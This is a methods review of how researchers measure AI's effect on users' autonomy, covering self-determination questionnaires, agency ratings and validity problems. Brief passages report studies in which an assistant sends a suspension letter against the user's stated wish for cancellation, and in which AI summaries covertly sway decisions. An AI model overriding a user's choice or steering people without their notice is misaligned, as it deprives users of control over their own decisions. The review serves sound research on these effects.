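# Measuring How AI Affects Its Users' Autonomy: Validity Problems in Questionnaires, Agency Experiments and Behavioural Measures

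## What user autonomy means and what measuring it requires

User autonomy is the extent to which the people who use a technology judge and act by their own values and reasons. The idea comes from moral philosophy, above all from Immanuel Kant, and psychologists, neuroscientists and designers of computer systems have since defined it in different ways. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on people and robots, note that the European Union's AI Act and the design principles of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers both require developers to attend to human autonomy, but offer limited guidance on what supports it in practice. Finding out what supports it requires a way to measure it, and the right measure depends on which definition of autonomy the researcher is using.

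Suppose a researcher recruits two thousand adults who each face a personal decision, such as whether to leave a job, have a knee operation or move in with a partner. The researcher randomly assigns half of them an AI assistant to talk the decision over with, and the other half a web search engine with AI summaries switched off. A month later, the researcher must say which group ended up more autonomous.

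Two real trials resemble this one but were designed to answer other questions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the advice groups said they had followed the advice, against 59.5% of the control group. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, did compare AI with web search, but it measured what people knew about politics. The 75% figure is not enough to show a loss of autonomy, because a person may follow advice after weighing it and agreeing, or because she would rather not think, and the figure doesn't separate the two. The control group's 59.5%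 is another reason for caution, since those participants had talked about hobbies.

### Four components

Felt autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and endorsing what one does. The concept comes from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. Deci and Ryan (2008) distinguish autonomous motivation, where a person acts with "a full sense of volition and choice", from controlled motivation, where she feels pressured towards a particular outcome. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) defines the opposite of autonomy as heteronomy, or regulation without self-endorsement. A person can therefore rely on a great deal of help and still feel autonomous, provided she endorses it. Glawe and colleagues give the example of a trusted employer who shares her staff's goals and can make clear demands while still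 supporting their autonomy. Similarly, a participant who relies on the assistant at every step, agrees with its reasoning and gladly takes the new job has high felt autonomy, while one who searched the web by himself but took the job because his father kept pressing him has little.

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, a review of human-computer interaction (HCI) research, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) cite a division between the feeling of agency, which is the perception of control in the moment, and the judgement of agency, which is the explicit conclusion afterwards that one caused the event. Grünbaum and Christensen (2020), in *Measures of agency*, instead separate control over one's body from control over outside events, and a distinctive feeling of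 control from the ability to tell which events one has caused. These two distinctions give four possible attributes where experimenters have often assumed one. Bodily control hardly matters for the advice trial, since a participant feels in control of her typing whatever the assistant replies. AI advice might weaken her sense that she brought about the decision and its consequences, which may arrive weeks later.

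Actual control is how far outcomes depend on what the user chooses, regardless of how much control she feels she has. The test is whether a different choice would have led to a different outcome. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants, some of whom asked an assistant to carry out a cancellation but received a suspension letter instead, based on the assistant's picture of the user from earlier exchanges. Of these participants, 75% sent the letter. Eleven of the senders still said that they finally wanted cancellation, so they completed the task but got an outcome they had not chosen. The other senders are harder to classify, because they may have reconsidered on their own or the letter may have led them to accept suspension without thinking it through.

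In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 participants had an AI agent write messages for them in a group discussion. In one condition the user had to approve every message. In another the agent sent messages by itself and consulted the user only when it detected possibly sensitive content. Users with fewer messages to approve reported *more* control, by 0.48 on the study's measure (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). This sense of control may not have been an illusion, because they were also better at spotting privacy leaks. A researcher who plans to measure actual control therefore has to decide whether she means formal control over each message or effective control over what private information is disclosed.

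Authenticity concerns whether the values and beliefs behind a choice are the person's own. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. For Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, a person must reflect on her motives and identify with them. John Christman adds a historical condition, that she must be able to accept those motives as part of the continuing story of her life. Others hold that some desires, such as the desire to be enslaved, cannot be autonomous however they arose. Authenticity is hard to measure because people can adapt their desires to the options they have. Jon Elster illustrated this with the old fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides he does not want them. Similarly, a participant whose assistant kept returning to the same two options may come to sincerely want one of them. She would honestly report full willingness, but her answer would not show whether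 the assistant had shaped that desire.

One person can be high on some of these and low on others. Suppose a nurse in the assistant group is thinking of leaving her hospital. She enjoys the conversations, feels no pressure and endorses the plan. Asked who made the decision, she says at once that she did. But the assistant's draft of her resignation letter gives a later leaving date than the one she chose, and she sends it unread. She has believed for only three weeks that seniority matters more than free evenings, and nobody, including her, can say with confidence where that belief came from. Suppose also that a man in the search group reads forty contradictory pages about his knee, feels harried, and thinks of his operation as the surgeon's decision. Yet he could have refused it, it took place because he signed, and he has wanted to keep walking in the hills for thirty years. The nurse ranks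 higher on felt autonomy and judgement of agency, but the man ranks higher on actual control and probably on authenticity.

Researchers have not settled how the components of autonomy relate. *What Constitutes Experiences of Autonomy in Digital Technology Use?* (2026), a scoping review, proposes that control lies in the technology and authenticity in the user's experience, and that together they make up a satisfied need for autonomy. This scheme is workable for research on experience, but it treats authenticity as a feeling, and the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour feels authentic. Glawe and colleagues leave open whether people need a sense of agency before they can have felt autonomy. A researcher who combines the components into one autonomy score assumes answers to these questions.

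### Latent variables, reliability and validity

A researcher can log what a participant chose and what then happened. She cannot log willingness. Felt autonomy is a latent variable, an attribute that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from answers to several questions, or items. The usual model treats each answer as a sum:

answer = item's baseline + (loading × attribute) + error

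The baseline is how high people tend to answer an item regardless of their level of the attribute. The loading is how strongly answers to the item rise with the attribute. Error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a passing mood, a misreading or a slip of the finger. Researchers use several items because the errors tend to cancel when the answers are added up, while the effects of the attribute accumulate. If answers to the items correlate, they reflect something in common, but the correlation doesn't show that it is autonomy.

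Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people in whatever the scale measures:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

A questionnaire meant to measure autonomy could be extremely reliable even if it actually measured how much people like their assistant. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is named after. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025), which develops a questionnaire about AI companions, describes it as the degree to which an instrument captures the theoretical abstraction behind it. No single test can establish construct validity, so researchers combine several kinds of evidence.

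Convergent evidence for a measure is its correlation with other measures of the same or a closely related attribute. Grünbaum and Christensen cite studies of the sense of agency in which two indirect measures, both supposed to reflect it, did not correlate with each other, and another in which such measures did not correlate with people's explicit ratings. They conclude that experimenters have been studying several things under one name. Noise is another possible explanation. Two scores with a reliability of 0.5 each cannot be expected to correlate above 0.5 even if they reflect the same attribute, so a weak correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the measures are.

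Discriminant evidence is a lack of strong correlation with measures of something else. This may be the most pressing kind for the advice trial, because people who find an assistant pleasant and useful may well rate it highly on any favourable statement. An "autonomy" score that rises and falls with satisfaction adds nothing to a satisfaction score. Criterion evidence is agreement with an outside standard, measured either at the same time or later. When the standard is measured later, this is often called predictive validity. Autonomy has no agreed outside standard, so researchers can at best test consequences that the theory implies, for example that people who scored high on felt autonomy are less likely to regret the decision a year later.

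Most of this evidence consists of correlations across people, so it bears on whether a scale ranks people correctly. The advice trial needs a scale that detects a difference between two groups. A scale can rank people well and still do this badly, because variation between people raises reliability but makes a group difference harder to detect. Suppose people's felt autonomy has a standard deviation of 1 point on a seven-point scale, measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the assistant lowers everyone's felt autonomy by 0.2 points. Reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80, which most researchers would accept. Against a total standard deviation of 1.12 points, the drop is a standardised effect of 0.18, and the researcher needs about 490 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the researcher instead recruits people who are more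 alike, with a true standard deviation of only 0.5, reliability falls to 0.50, which looks poor. But the same 0.2-point drop is now a standardised effect of 0.28, and about 200 people per group are enough.

Questionnaire wording can also make an effect harder to detect, because one decision will barely change how people rate statements about life in general. If most participants already answer six out of seven, scores have little room to rise. Measuring everyone beforehand lets researchers remove much of the stable variation between participants, provided that people use the scale in the same way both times.

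Scale developers can check sensitivity directly by creating conditions that ought to differ. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) did this for two new scales across three studies with 409 participants. As predicted, participants gave the highest ratings to human partners, lower ones to a program that followed fixed rules, and the lowest to a program that had learned by trial and reward. On one of the scales, the items about the self separated high scorers from low scorers less well than the items about the partner or the team. This should worry autonomy researchers, because autonomy items are nearly all about the self.

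### How researchers measure autonomy now

Glawe and colleagues searched five databases and found 22 empirical studies, published between 2011 and early 2024, of human autonomy or the sense of agency in people interacting with robots. Fifteen concerned autonomy, and twelve of those used questionnaire scales, mostly with a definition from self-determination theory. Seven concerned the sense of agency, and five of those used intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. Only two papers used the same questionnaire. Four studies relied on a single item, so measurement error can't be separated from the attribute being measured. None of the 22 combined research on autonomy with research on the sense of agency.

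As a result, the findings are hard to combine into a general conclusion. Two experiments in the review found that people had a lower sense of agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone. A survey of hospitality workers in China found higher autonomy among those whose jobs involved service robots. It is unclear whether these findings conflict, because control over a laboratory task and willingness at work are different attributes in different people. Glawe and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis because the studies differed so much. Their review also excluded assistants without a body, such as chatbots, so it describes research practices in a neighbouring field more than the state of research on AI advice.

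Bennett and colleagues reviewed a broader set of 161 papers on human-computer interaction from 1990 to 2022 and found that the confusion began earlier, with the definitions. Only 58 of the papers defined autonomy or agency explicitly, and in 55 the meaning was unclear or inconsistent. Bennett and colleagues call the two terms "umbrella constructs", meaning labels that cover many different ideas. Eighty papers dealt only with what users could materially do, 46 only with what they experienced, and 33 with both. Just 24 considered how technology shapes users' identity, values and goals. Few therefore addressed authenticity in the sense of where values come from, which seems to be the component of autonomy that a persuasive conversational assistant is most likely to affect.

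Interest has grown since, and *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of how HCI research treats the self, counts 72 papers that raise concerns about agency and autonomy. One concern is that AI systems manipulate users' *perceived* autonomy. If they do, a questionnaire that measures it will record the manipulation as a benefit.

Current practice often resembles the short scale in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of people preparing for a negotiation. The scale measures "decision agency" with three items: whether participants felt they controlled the preparation; whether they could choose which information or suggestions to use, revise or ignore; and whether they felt constrained by the system (reverse-scored). All three are worth measuring, but they are different things. A participant may have been free to use, revise or ignore every suggestion and still have felt constrained, and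 the average of her answers will hide that.

### How AI can disturb the measure

Random assignment makes the two groups in the advice trial alike at the start, apart from chance differences. But a question may not work the same way in both groups at the end, because a month of using an assistant can change how people answer it as well as how autonomous they are.

Using the assistant can change what a question refers to. In the item about choosing which suggestions to use or ignore, people with the assistant would take "suggestions" to mean the recommendations it gave them personally, with reasons, in conversation, while people with a search engine might think of a page of links, advice from a stranger's blog, or nothing they would call a suggestion. The two groups may then answer differently even if they don't differ in autonomy.

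AI use can also change the standard that users apply in their ratings. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Over the week, participants changed their views of how competent, useful and close the model was, and repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. They may have learned what the model could do, or their standard may have shifted, and the trial was not designed to distinguish the two. The same could happen to ratings of autonomy. After a month in which the assistant has sorted her options for her, a user may regard picking from a ranked list of three as a completely free choice, and rate her autonomy six where she would once have rated it four. Her ratings could as easily fall if experience with the assistant makes her more alert to being steered.

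Finally, the assistant can affect what the user is able to notice. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown alongside information from other users, compared the source that swayed participants with the one they ranked as more influential. The AI summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked it the stronger, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. Users can be partly aware of an AI's influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants whose AI drew on their personal context made different decisions and reported feeling more influenced. But this awareness did not appear to protect them, and the study detected no other change in how they rated the AI. A direct question about influence may therefore detect some, but not all, of the influence that general ratings miss. If an assistant steers a choice without the user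 noticing, her felt autonomy can stay as high as before, and the two groups in the trial may score the same.

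## Autonomy questionnaires from self-determination theory

Researchers usually measure felt autonomy with questionnaires from self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling effective at what one does) and relatedness (feeling close to other people). The main questionnaire is the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS). *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, a study of the scale across 22 languages and 32 countries, describes it as arguably the most widely used measure of these needs. The BPNSFS is the obvious first candidate for the advice trial.

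### How the BPNSFS works

The scale has 24 items. For each need, four items describe satisfaction and four describe frustration. One autonomy satisfaction item is "I feel my choices express who I really am", and one autonomy frustration item is "I feel forced to do many things I wouldn't choose to do". Respondents rate how true each statement is of them at this point in their lives, from 1 (not true at all) to 5 (completely true). The developers began with 42 items and kept 24 after analysing answers from 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru.

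*Manual of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)* (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to turn the ratings into scores. Suppose a participant's autonomy satisfaction ratings average 4.25 and her autonomy frustration ratings average 2.25. A researcher can report the two numbers separately, or reverse the frustration score by subtracting it from 6, which gives 3.75, and average the two into a single autonomy score of 4.0. Some researchers have instead pooled all three needs. That would be a bad choice for the advice trial, because an assistant that made people feel competent while taking over their decisions could leave the pooled score unchanged. The manual recommends no single method, so the trial's plan should fix one in advance to prevent the researcher from trying them all and publishing whichever shows an effect.

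Reliability varies from sample to sample. Vergara-Morales and Del Valle (2021), in *From the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction to Intrinsic Motivation*, gave a Spanish version to 580 first-year students in Chile, with seven answer options instead of five, and analysed the satisfaction items. Reliability was 0.77 for competence and 0.75 for relatedness, but only 0.61 for autonomy. At that level, a trial needs about 1.6 times as many participants to detect the same true difference as it would with an error-free scale. The students averaged 6.03 out of 7 across the three needs, which is close to the maximum.

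Other samples have given better results. In a study of 1,950 Australian school leaders (Marsh, Ryan and colleagues, 2025, *Basic Psychological Needs Under Constrained Autonomy*), the items had an average loading of 0.68 on the attributes they were supposed to measure. Four items with that loading have a reliability of about 0.77. Using all eight autonomy items would raise reliability further if the satisfaction and frustration items measure the same attribute, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

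### The dispute over need frustration

In self-determination theory, frustration is more than a lack of satisfaction. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues give the example of a child who takes no particular interest in a lesson. Her need for autonomy is not satisfied, but it is frustrated only if she is acting against her own will. On this view, frustration always implies low satisfaction, but not the reverse, so the two should have a moderate negative correlation. The distinction would matter to a company that makes an assistant. If the assistant offers bland, generic options, users may feel little sense of choice, and better options would help. If it keeps pressing them towards one option, the company needs to stop that.

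Murphy, Watts and colleagues (2023) argue, from a conceptual analysis and data from eight samples, that the BPNSFS probably does not validly measure frustration. They think the apparent distinction comes mainly from the direction of the wording. Every satisfaction item describes something good and every frustration item describes something bad. Some people tend to agree with statements whatever the content, which raises their scores on both kinds of item. Suppose that autonomy is really a single attribute running from frustrated to satisfied, and leave random error aside:

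satisfaction score = autonomy + tendency to agree

frustration score = −autonomy + tendency to agree

If the tendency to agree is unrelated to autonomy and its variance is *c* times that of autonomy, the correlation between the two scores is (*c* − 1) / (*c* + 1). The correlation is −1 when there is no tendency to agree, and it moves towards zero as *c* rises towards 1. A factor analysis (a method that groups items by how their answers correlate) may then find two attributes where there is only one.

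In *How Can Students Feel More Vital Amidst Severe Restrictions?*, Martinek, Carmignola and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,849 students at universities in Austria and Germany during the coronavirus pandemic. They found correlations from −0.76 to −0.92 between satisfaction and frustration of the same need. Under the simple model above, a tendency to agree would produce that range if its variance were only 4% to 14% of the variance of the need itself. A model with six separate attributes fitted their data much better than a model with only two, general satisfaction and general frustration. But this comparison mainly shows that autonomy, competence and relatedness differ from one another. To test whether frustration is separate from satisfaction, they would have had to compare the six-attribute model with one that has three bipolar needs plus an effect of wording.

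Payne and Schimmack (2025), in *Need satisfaction and frustration are not distinct*, reached the same conclusion as Murphy and colleagues. They found that the scale measures three bipolar needs, and cautioned against drawing conclusions from differences between satisfaction and frustration scores. *Testing bipolarity* (2024), a more general methods paper, argues that measurement error often keeps real opposites from correlating near −1, loading on a single factor, or having equal and opposite relations with other variables. A correlation of −0.76 could therefore reflect either one attribute or two closely related ones.

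Marsh and colleagues defend the distinction between satisfaction and frustration. Their school leaders answered the BPNSFS in 2018, 2019 or both, and 53% took part in both years. The researchers estimated the correlations between scores in the two years, correcting for random error and apparently using absolute values. The average correlation was 0.70 for the same aspect of the same need (autonomy frustration in both years, for example), 0.51 for satisfaction and frustration of the same need, and 0.31 for the same aspect of two different needs. A model that merged satisfaction and frustration within each need fitted substantially worse than the six-part model.

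These results show that the six-part pattern is stable over a year, but not what causes it, because the leaders answered identically worded items both times and a person's tendency to agree with statements could easily last a year. Marsh and colleagues describe comparing answers over time as a relatively weak test of this kind, closer to checking whether people answer consistently than to comparing different ways of measuring. The figures also suggest that satisfaction and frustration overlap considerably. If 0.70 is about the highest correlation possible across the year, then 0.51 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.73 between them.

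Their other evidence comes from 64 features of the leaders' work and well-being. Burnout and workload stress correlated more strongly with frustration than with satisfaction, as the theory predicts. But the leaders reported burnout and stress in questionnaires too, and people who readily agree with unpleasant statements may report both more frustration and more burnout. The paper cites neither Murphy and colleagues nor Payne and Schimmack, so it leaves their objection about wording unanswered.

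The critics' analyses are also limited, because satisfaction and frustration may move in opposite directions in ordinary life and still respond differently to a particular technology. Monthly records of heating and air conditioning in a house would show a strong negative correlation, even though the owner can switch on either one without the other. Only an experiment that tries to change satisfaction or frustration without changing the other can test whether they respond differently. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues describe an experiment in which 289 adolescents read about a parent making a request in a controlling, neutral or supportive way. The experimenters scored only frustration, so their results can't show whether satisfaction changed by the same amount.

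A better test for AI would randomly vary how many worthwhile options an assistant offers and how hard it presses for one of them. It would also need items that separate wording from content. Some would describe frustration through the absence of pressure ("Nobody pushed me towards a particular option"), and others low satisfaction in negative terms ("I had no real choice"). If pressing raised frustration under both kinds of wording without changing satisfaction, the theory would have much stronger support.

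### What a study can report about frustration

A researcher who uses only the BPNSFS should not report that an AI system frustrates autonomy as distinct from satisfying it less. Suppose the assistant group in the advice trial scores 0.2 points lower on satisfaction and 0.2 points higher on frustration than the search group. If autonomy is one bipolar attribute, both differences reflect the same effect, and reporting them as separate harms counts it twice.

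Now suppose frustration is 0.2 points higher while satisfaction is the same. The theory predicts this pattern for active pressure, but a fall of 0.1 in autonomy together with a rise of 0.1 in the tendency to agree would produce the same scores. Random assignment does not rule this out, because using a chatbot for a month might itself raise the tendency to agree.

The safer primary outcome is a single autonomy score averaging the satisfaction items with the reverse-scored frustration items. In the simple model, the tendency to agree raises one half of that score and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels out. The researcher can still publish the two halves separately as exploratory results.

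To claim that an assistant put pressure on people, the researcher needs evidence about what the assistant did. *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* (2024), a review of 31 need scales, distinguishes need frustration, which is an experience, from need thwarting, which is what other people or the surroundings do to a person. Thwarting does not always lead to frustration, since someone may be under heavy pressure to do things a certain way and still do them as she likes. The review also criticises items that combine the two, such as those about feeling incompetent *because of* what one has been told. "I felt trapped because of the assistant's advice" would have the same problem, because someone who disagrees may not have felt trapped, or may have felt trapped for some other reason. The trial should use separate questions to measure how trapped people felt and how much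 the assistant pressured them.

According to the review, "need frustration" usually just meant low satisfaction in studies from before 2011, so researchers can't cite those studies as evidence that frustration is separate from low satisfaction.

### Versions for technology

The general BPNSFS covers a person's life as a whole, and several groups have developed tools for technology in particular. METUX, short for Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience, is a framework that Peters and colleagues published in 2018. It divides the effects of a technology on people's needs into six spheres:

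- adoption, or how people come to use the technology
- interaction with its interface
- the task it helps with
- the wider behaviour that the task belongs to
- the user's life as a whole
- society

In the advice trial, the researcher decides who gets the assistant, so participants have little autonomy in adoption whatever the product is like. At the interface, a participant might be able to interrupt the assistant, edit her questions and change the subject whenever she likes. Her task is to decide whether to leave her job, and the wider behaviour is managing her career. An assistant could give her excellent control over the conversation and still supply every option she considers. She could answer an item such as "I felt free when using the assistant" about either the conversation or the decision.

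Peters and colleagues also proposed questionnaires for adoption, the interface, the task and life as a whole. But *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use*, a later paper, argues that nobody had yet rigorously developed and validated a need scale for technology. It introduces the BPN-TU, which has three items each for autonomy, competence, relatedness to other people and relatedness to the technology itself. The developers wrote 85 items, reduced them to 24 after interviews with five experts and five lay people, and then kept 12. They tested the scale in four studies with 821 participants.

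| Technology | Participants | What participants did | Reliability of the autonomy items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking chatbot | 355, mostly from an Austrian online panel | Watched a video of it | 0.90 |
| Powered exoskeleton | 120, recruited through a university | Did simulated factory work while wearing it | 0.66 |
| AI voice assistant | 124, recruited through a university | Solved puzzles in a virtual-reality game, with its help if needed | 0.86 |
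| Rehabilitation robot | 222 with a long-term health condition or disability | Watched a video of it | 0.87 |

In two of the four studies, with 577 of the 821 participants, people rated a system they had only watched. They could judge how much control they might have, but they had made no decisions with it. The voice assistant study is the closest to the advice trial, but the assistant helped players save a fictional planet, so they had no personal stake in following its hints. None of the four studies followed people through weeks of ordinary use.

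The autonomy items also cover a different part of autonomy than the BPNSFS does. The paper defines autonomy as feeling control over one's own decisions and actions, which is closer to the sense of agency than to willingness. A patient who willingly leaves a decision to her surgeon may feel little control over it, so she would score differently under the two definitions.

The BPN-TU's developers dropped its only reverse-worded autonomy item because it was weakly related to the rest, which is common with such items. As a result, a tendency to agree raises the autonomy score with nothing to offset it. Enthusiasm for the product could also raise the score. Among people who watched the banking chatbot, autonomy scores correlated at 0.68 with expecting the chatbot to be useful and at 0.64 with intending to use it. The developers used a generous threshold, treating any correlation below 0.85 as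 evidence that two scales measure different things. If an assistant raised BPN-TU autonomy in the advice trial, the researcher would have to check whether it had simply impressed people. The scale also has no frustration items, so researchers can't use it to address the dispute over frustration.

*The Basic Needs in Games Scale (BANGS)* (Ballou, Denisova and colleagues, 2023) introduced a questionnaire about video game players' needs because existing scales either left out frustration or measured it in a way that may not suit games. Co-author Richard Ryan is a founder of self-determination theory and also co-wrote the BPNSFS manual, so the criticism comes from within the tradition. General frustration items might transfer badly to games because a player who feels forced to do something can usually stop playing, whereas a pupil can't walk out of a lesson. Chatbot users can leave just as easily,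 so few of them may report feeling forced even if the chatbot shapes what they do. However, BANGS is about video games, and replacing "game" with "assistant" in its items would create a new, untested scale.

Huang, Desmet and Mugge (2025) cover designed products more broadly in *Introducing the Fundamental User Needs (FUN) Scales*. They began with 780 candidate items, and their scales measure both satisfaction and frustration across a wider set of needs than the usual three. This breadth is useful for comparing products, but it makes the questionnaire long for a trial about one need.

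In *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control in the Age of Autonomous Technologies*, Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026) come closest to the distinction the advice trial needs, with separate scales for loss of autonomy and loss of personal control, which earlier research had conflated. They surveyed separate samples about autonomous driving and autonomous shopping. Perceived loss of autonomy mattered more to people's acceptance of the technology for shopping, which the researchers class as a task with personal meaning, and perceived loss of control mattered more for driving, which they class as practical. Leaving a job or moving in with a partner surely has personal meaning, so these results suggest measuring loss of autonomy in the advice trial.

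Two problems limit how well the scales apply to advisers. A self-driving car or an automatic shopper does the task for the user, while an adviser leaves her to act, so she may lose influence over a decision without delegating it. Questions about *loss* also require people to compare the present with the past. A participant in the search group has searched the web for years and may have no "before" in mind. If so, the two groups would be answering different questions, even with identical wording.

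### What the autonomy items record about advice

The case of the nurse in the previous section, who used an AI assistant while deciding whether to leave her hospital, shows what the eight BPNSFS autonomy items can and cannot measure.

Three of the four frustration items concern doing things because one has to, being under pressure to do too many things, and days that feel like a chain of obligations. A nurse on night shifts may agree with all three, whatever her AI assistant is like. If the assistant writes her emails and fills in her forms, she may agree less because she has more free time. Her autonomy score would then rise even if the assistant had also taken over her career decision. The remaining item, about feeling forced to do things she wouldn't choose, would detect open coercion but would usually miss a friendly recommendation, which rarely feels like force.

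Among the satisfaction items, the one about doing what really interests her mainly concerns her activities so far, so a new career plan might not affect her answer until she has started the new job. The item about a sense of choice and freedom is more relevant, but it does not cover where the choices came from. If the assistant describes three possible careers when she had seen only one, her sense of choice may rise for a good reason, but it may rise just as much if the assistant left out a fourth career that she would have preferred.

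The two items closest to the trial's question are about whether her decisions reflect what she really wants and whether her choices express who she really is. Suppose the assistant suggested a post in hospital administration, she accepted, and she now rates the second of these items 5. Several histories would lead to that answer:

- She had wanted such a post for years, and the assistant helped her to admit it.
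- The assistant told her early on that she was "someone who needs security". She came to see herself that way, and the post suits this new picture of herself.
- She was thinking of her marriage, her friends and her garden, and the new job hardly entered her mind.

The item measures how well her choices fit her current self-image. In the second history, the assistant shaped both the choice and that self-image, so we can't tell from a perfect fit whether the values were hers to begin with. A low rating would be equally hard to interpret. She might reject the statement because the assistant had pushed her, or because she took the post to pay off a debt and never thought it expressed anything about her.

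The researcher can reduce this ambiguity by naming the decision in the item, as in "My decision about my job reflects what I really want," which rules out answers about the garden. To tell the other two histories apart, she needs to know what the nurse wanted before the conversation, so she should ask participants to write down their options and priorities at the start. Even then, a change of mind may come from good reasons or from steering that the nurse never noticed.

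### Whole lives, single tasks and slow losses

Naming the decision also makes the measure more sensitive. Suppose that people rating their lives in general consider about twenty activities and decisions and weight them equally. If a ten-minute conversation lowers felt autonomy about one of those decisions by a full point on the five-point scale, which is a large effect, the general rating falls by only 0.05 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, that is a standardised effect of 0.07, and a trial with 1,000 people in each group has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. A null result on the general BPNSFS would therefore be weak evidence that the conversation did no harm.

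Questions about a single task avoid this dilution but can miss a gradual loss. A participant might consult the assistant about one decision a week in January and about twenty a week in June, by which time she no longer thinks of options before she asks. She might still rate her autonomy 6 out of 7 after each conversation, perhaps rightly, because each piece of advice is sensible and she could have refused it. Her average would be 6 in both months, because each rating covers a single conversation and not how many of her decisions she now brings to the assistant.

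A study of both kinds of effect needs questions about the decision straight after the conversation and questions about life in general months later. The BPNSFS also has an English diary version, in which people rate each day. This is a reasonable compromise, because a ten-minute conversation is a larger part of one day than of life in general. The manual lists versions for a single situation in Dutch and French but not in English, and no version for AI. Anyone who writes one should at least check that the new items still belong together and that people understand them as intended. The items also need to work the same way in both groups and on both occasions, which is called measurement invariance. Commercial use of the scale requires written permission.

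### Can willing dependence be autonomous?

Self-determination theorists could reply that some of these worries confuse autonomy with independence. Martinek and colleagues draw this distinction in discussing the restrictions of spring 2020. Students had lost much of their individual freedom, but according to the theory they could still satisfy their need for autonomy if they understood the reasons for the rules and identified with the goals. By the same reasoning, the nurse's high score need not be an error, because she may have thought about the advice and agreed with it.

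This is a good answer to anyone who treats reliance itself as a loss. People depend on doctors, lawyers and friends for advice, and a measure that lowered their scores for doing so would mostly record how often they ask for help. But the answer holds only under certain conditions, which the BPNSFS does not check. No item covers whether the nurse understands why the assistant recommended the post, or whether the reasons it gave were the real ones. If the company behind the assistant earned a fee from the hospital, she would have agreed under a false impression of the advice. A researcher could ask participants to explain the recommendation in their own words. If the company knows of a hidden influence, the researcher could then reveal it and ask participants whether they still stand by their decision.

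Self-determination theory also offers questionnaires about people's reasons for acting. These classify reasons by how far a person has accepted them as her own. Someone may act to gain a reward or avoid punishment (external regulation), to avoid guilt or shame (introjected regulation), because she values the goal (identified regulation), or because she enjoys the activity (intrinsic motivation). In the UK trial of AI advice, such questions could have distinguished people who followed the advice because they would have felt foolish ignoring it from those who thought it served their goals. Martinek and colleagues found that the more autonomous kinds of motivation mediated the link between students' need for autonomy and their vitality, though a single survey can't establish causation.

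A short set of such items about one piece of advice would probably suit the advice trial better than the general BPNSFS, although it would need its own validation. It would identify participants who followed the advice because they felt guilty or pressured, but it would not distinguish the nurse who had long wanted to leave the wards from the nurse who began to value security three weeks ago because an assistant told her she did. Both would say the new post serves a goal they value.

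## Ratings of felt control

The questionnaires from self-determination theory measure whether people act willingly. To measure whether people feel that they caused something, experimenters usually ask them directly, using a numbered scale. The answer is called a judgement of agency, and the question is easy to add to almost any study. Its main weakness is that people judge how much control they had partly by how good the outcome was, and AI assistants often improve the outcome.

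### Single ratings and the Sense of Agency Scale

Many experimenters ask one question after each trial. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from earlier research: how far participants were responsible for a change they perceived, how far they felt "in control" during a computer game, and how far they thought their action had caused an effect. These questions can have different answers. The nurse who left her hospital could hold herself responsible for resigning and know that her letter caused it, yet not have felt in control. *The development of a sense of control scale* points out that experimenters had used very different measures of control and that very few had studied how to construct them.

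Tapal and colleagues wanted to measure something more general, a person's beliefs about being an agent in any situation. They wrote 36 statements, asked 236 students in Israel to rate them from 1 to 7, and kept 13. They expected the items to reflect one attribute but found two, positive agency (e.g. "I am in full control of what I do") and negative agency (e.g. "My actions just happen without my intention"). After dropping two items that were related to both attributes, they found the same pattern in a second sample of 408 Israeli adults. Reliability was between 0.75 and 0.80.

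Every positive agency item describes having control and every negative one describes lacking it, so the dispute about wording in need questionnaires applies here too. Positive and negative agency correlated at −0.39 in the first sample. In the simple model from the previous section, a single attribute would produce that correlation only if the tendency to agree varied 44% as much as agency. The Austrian and German student data on needs required far less variation in the tendency to agree, so wording is less likely to be the whole explanation here.

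The scale would be a poor outcome measure for the advice trial. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, their scores correlated with the first ones at 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative agency, after correction for measurement error. This stability is desirable in a measure of general beliefs, but it doesn't show that the scale would detect the effect of a conversation with an assistant. Career advice seems unlikely to change someone's answer to "My movements are automatic—my body simply makes them". A researcher could use the scale before the trial, to check whether the assistant affects people differently if they already doubt their own agency. She would need a validated English version, because Tapal and colleagues tested the scale in Hebrew and warned against assuming that the results apply to other languages. *Measuring the Sense of Agency* later validated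 a French version, and *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)* validated a Turkish one.

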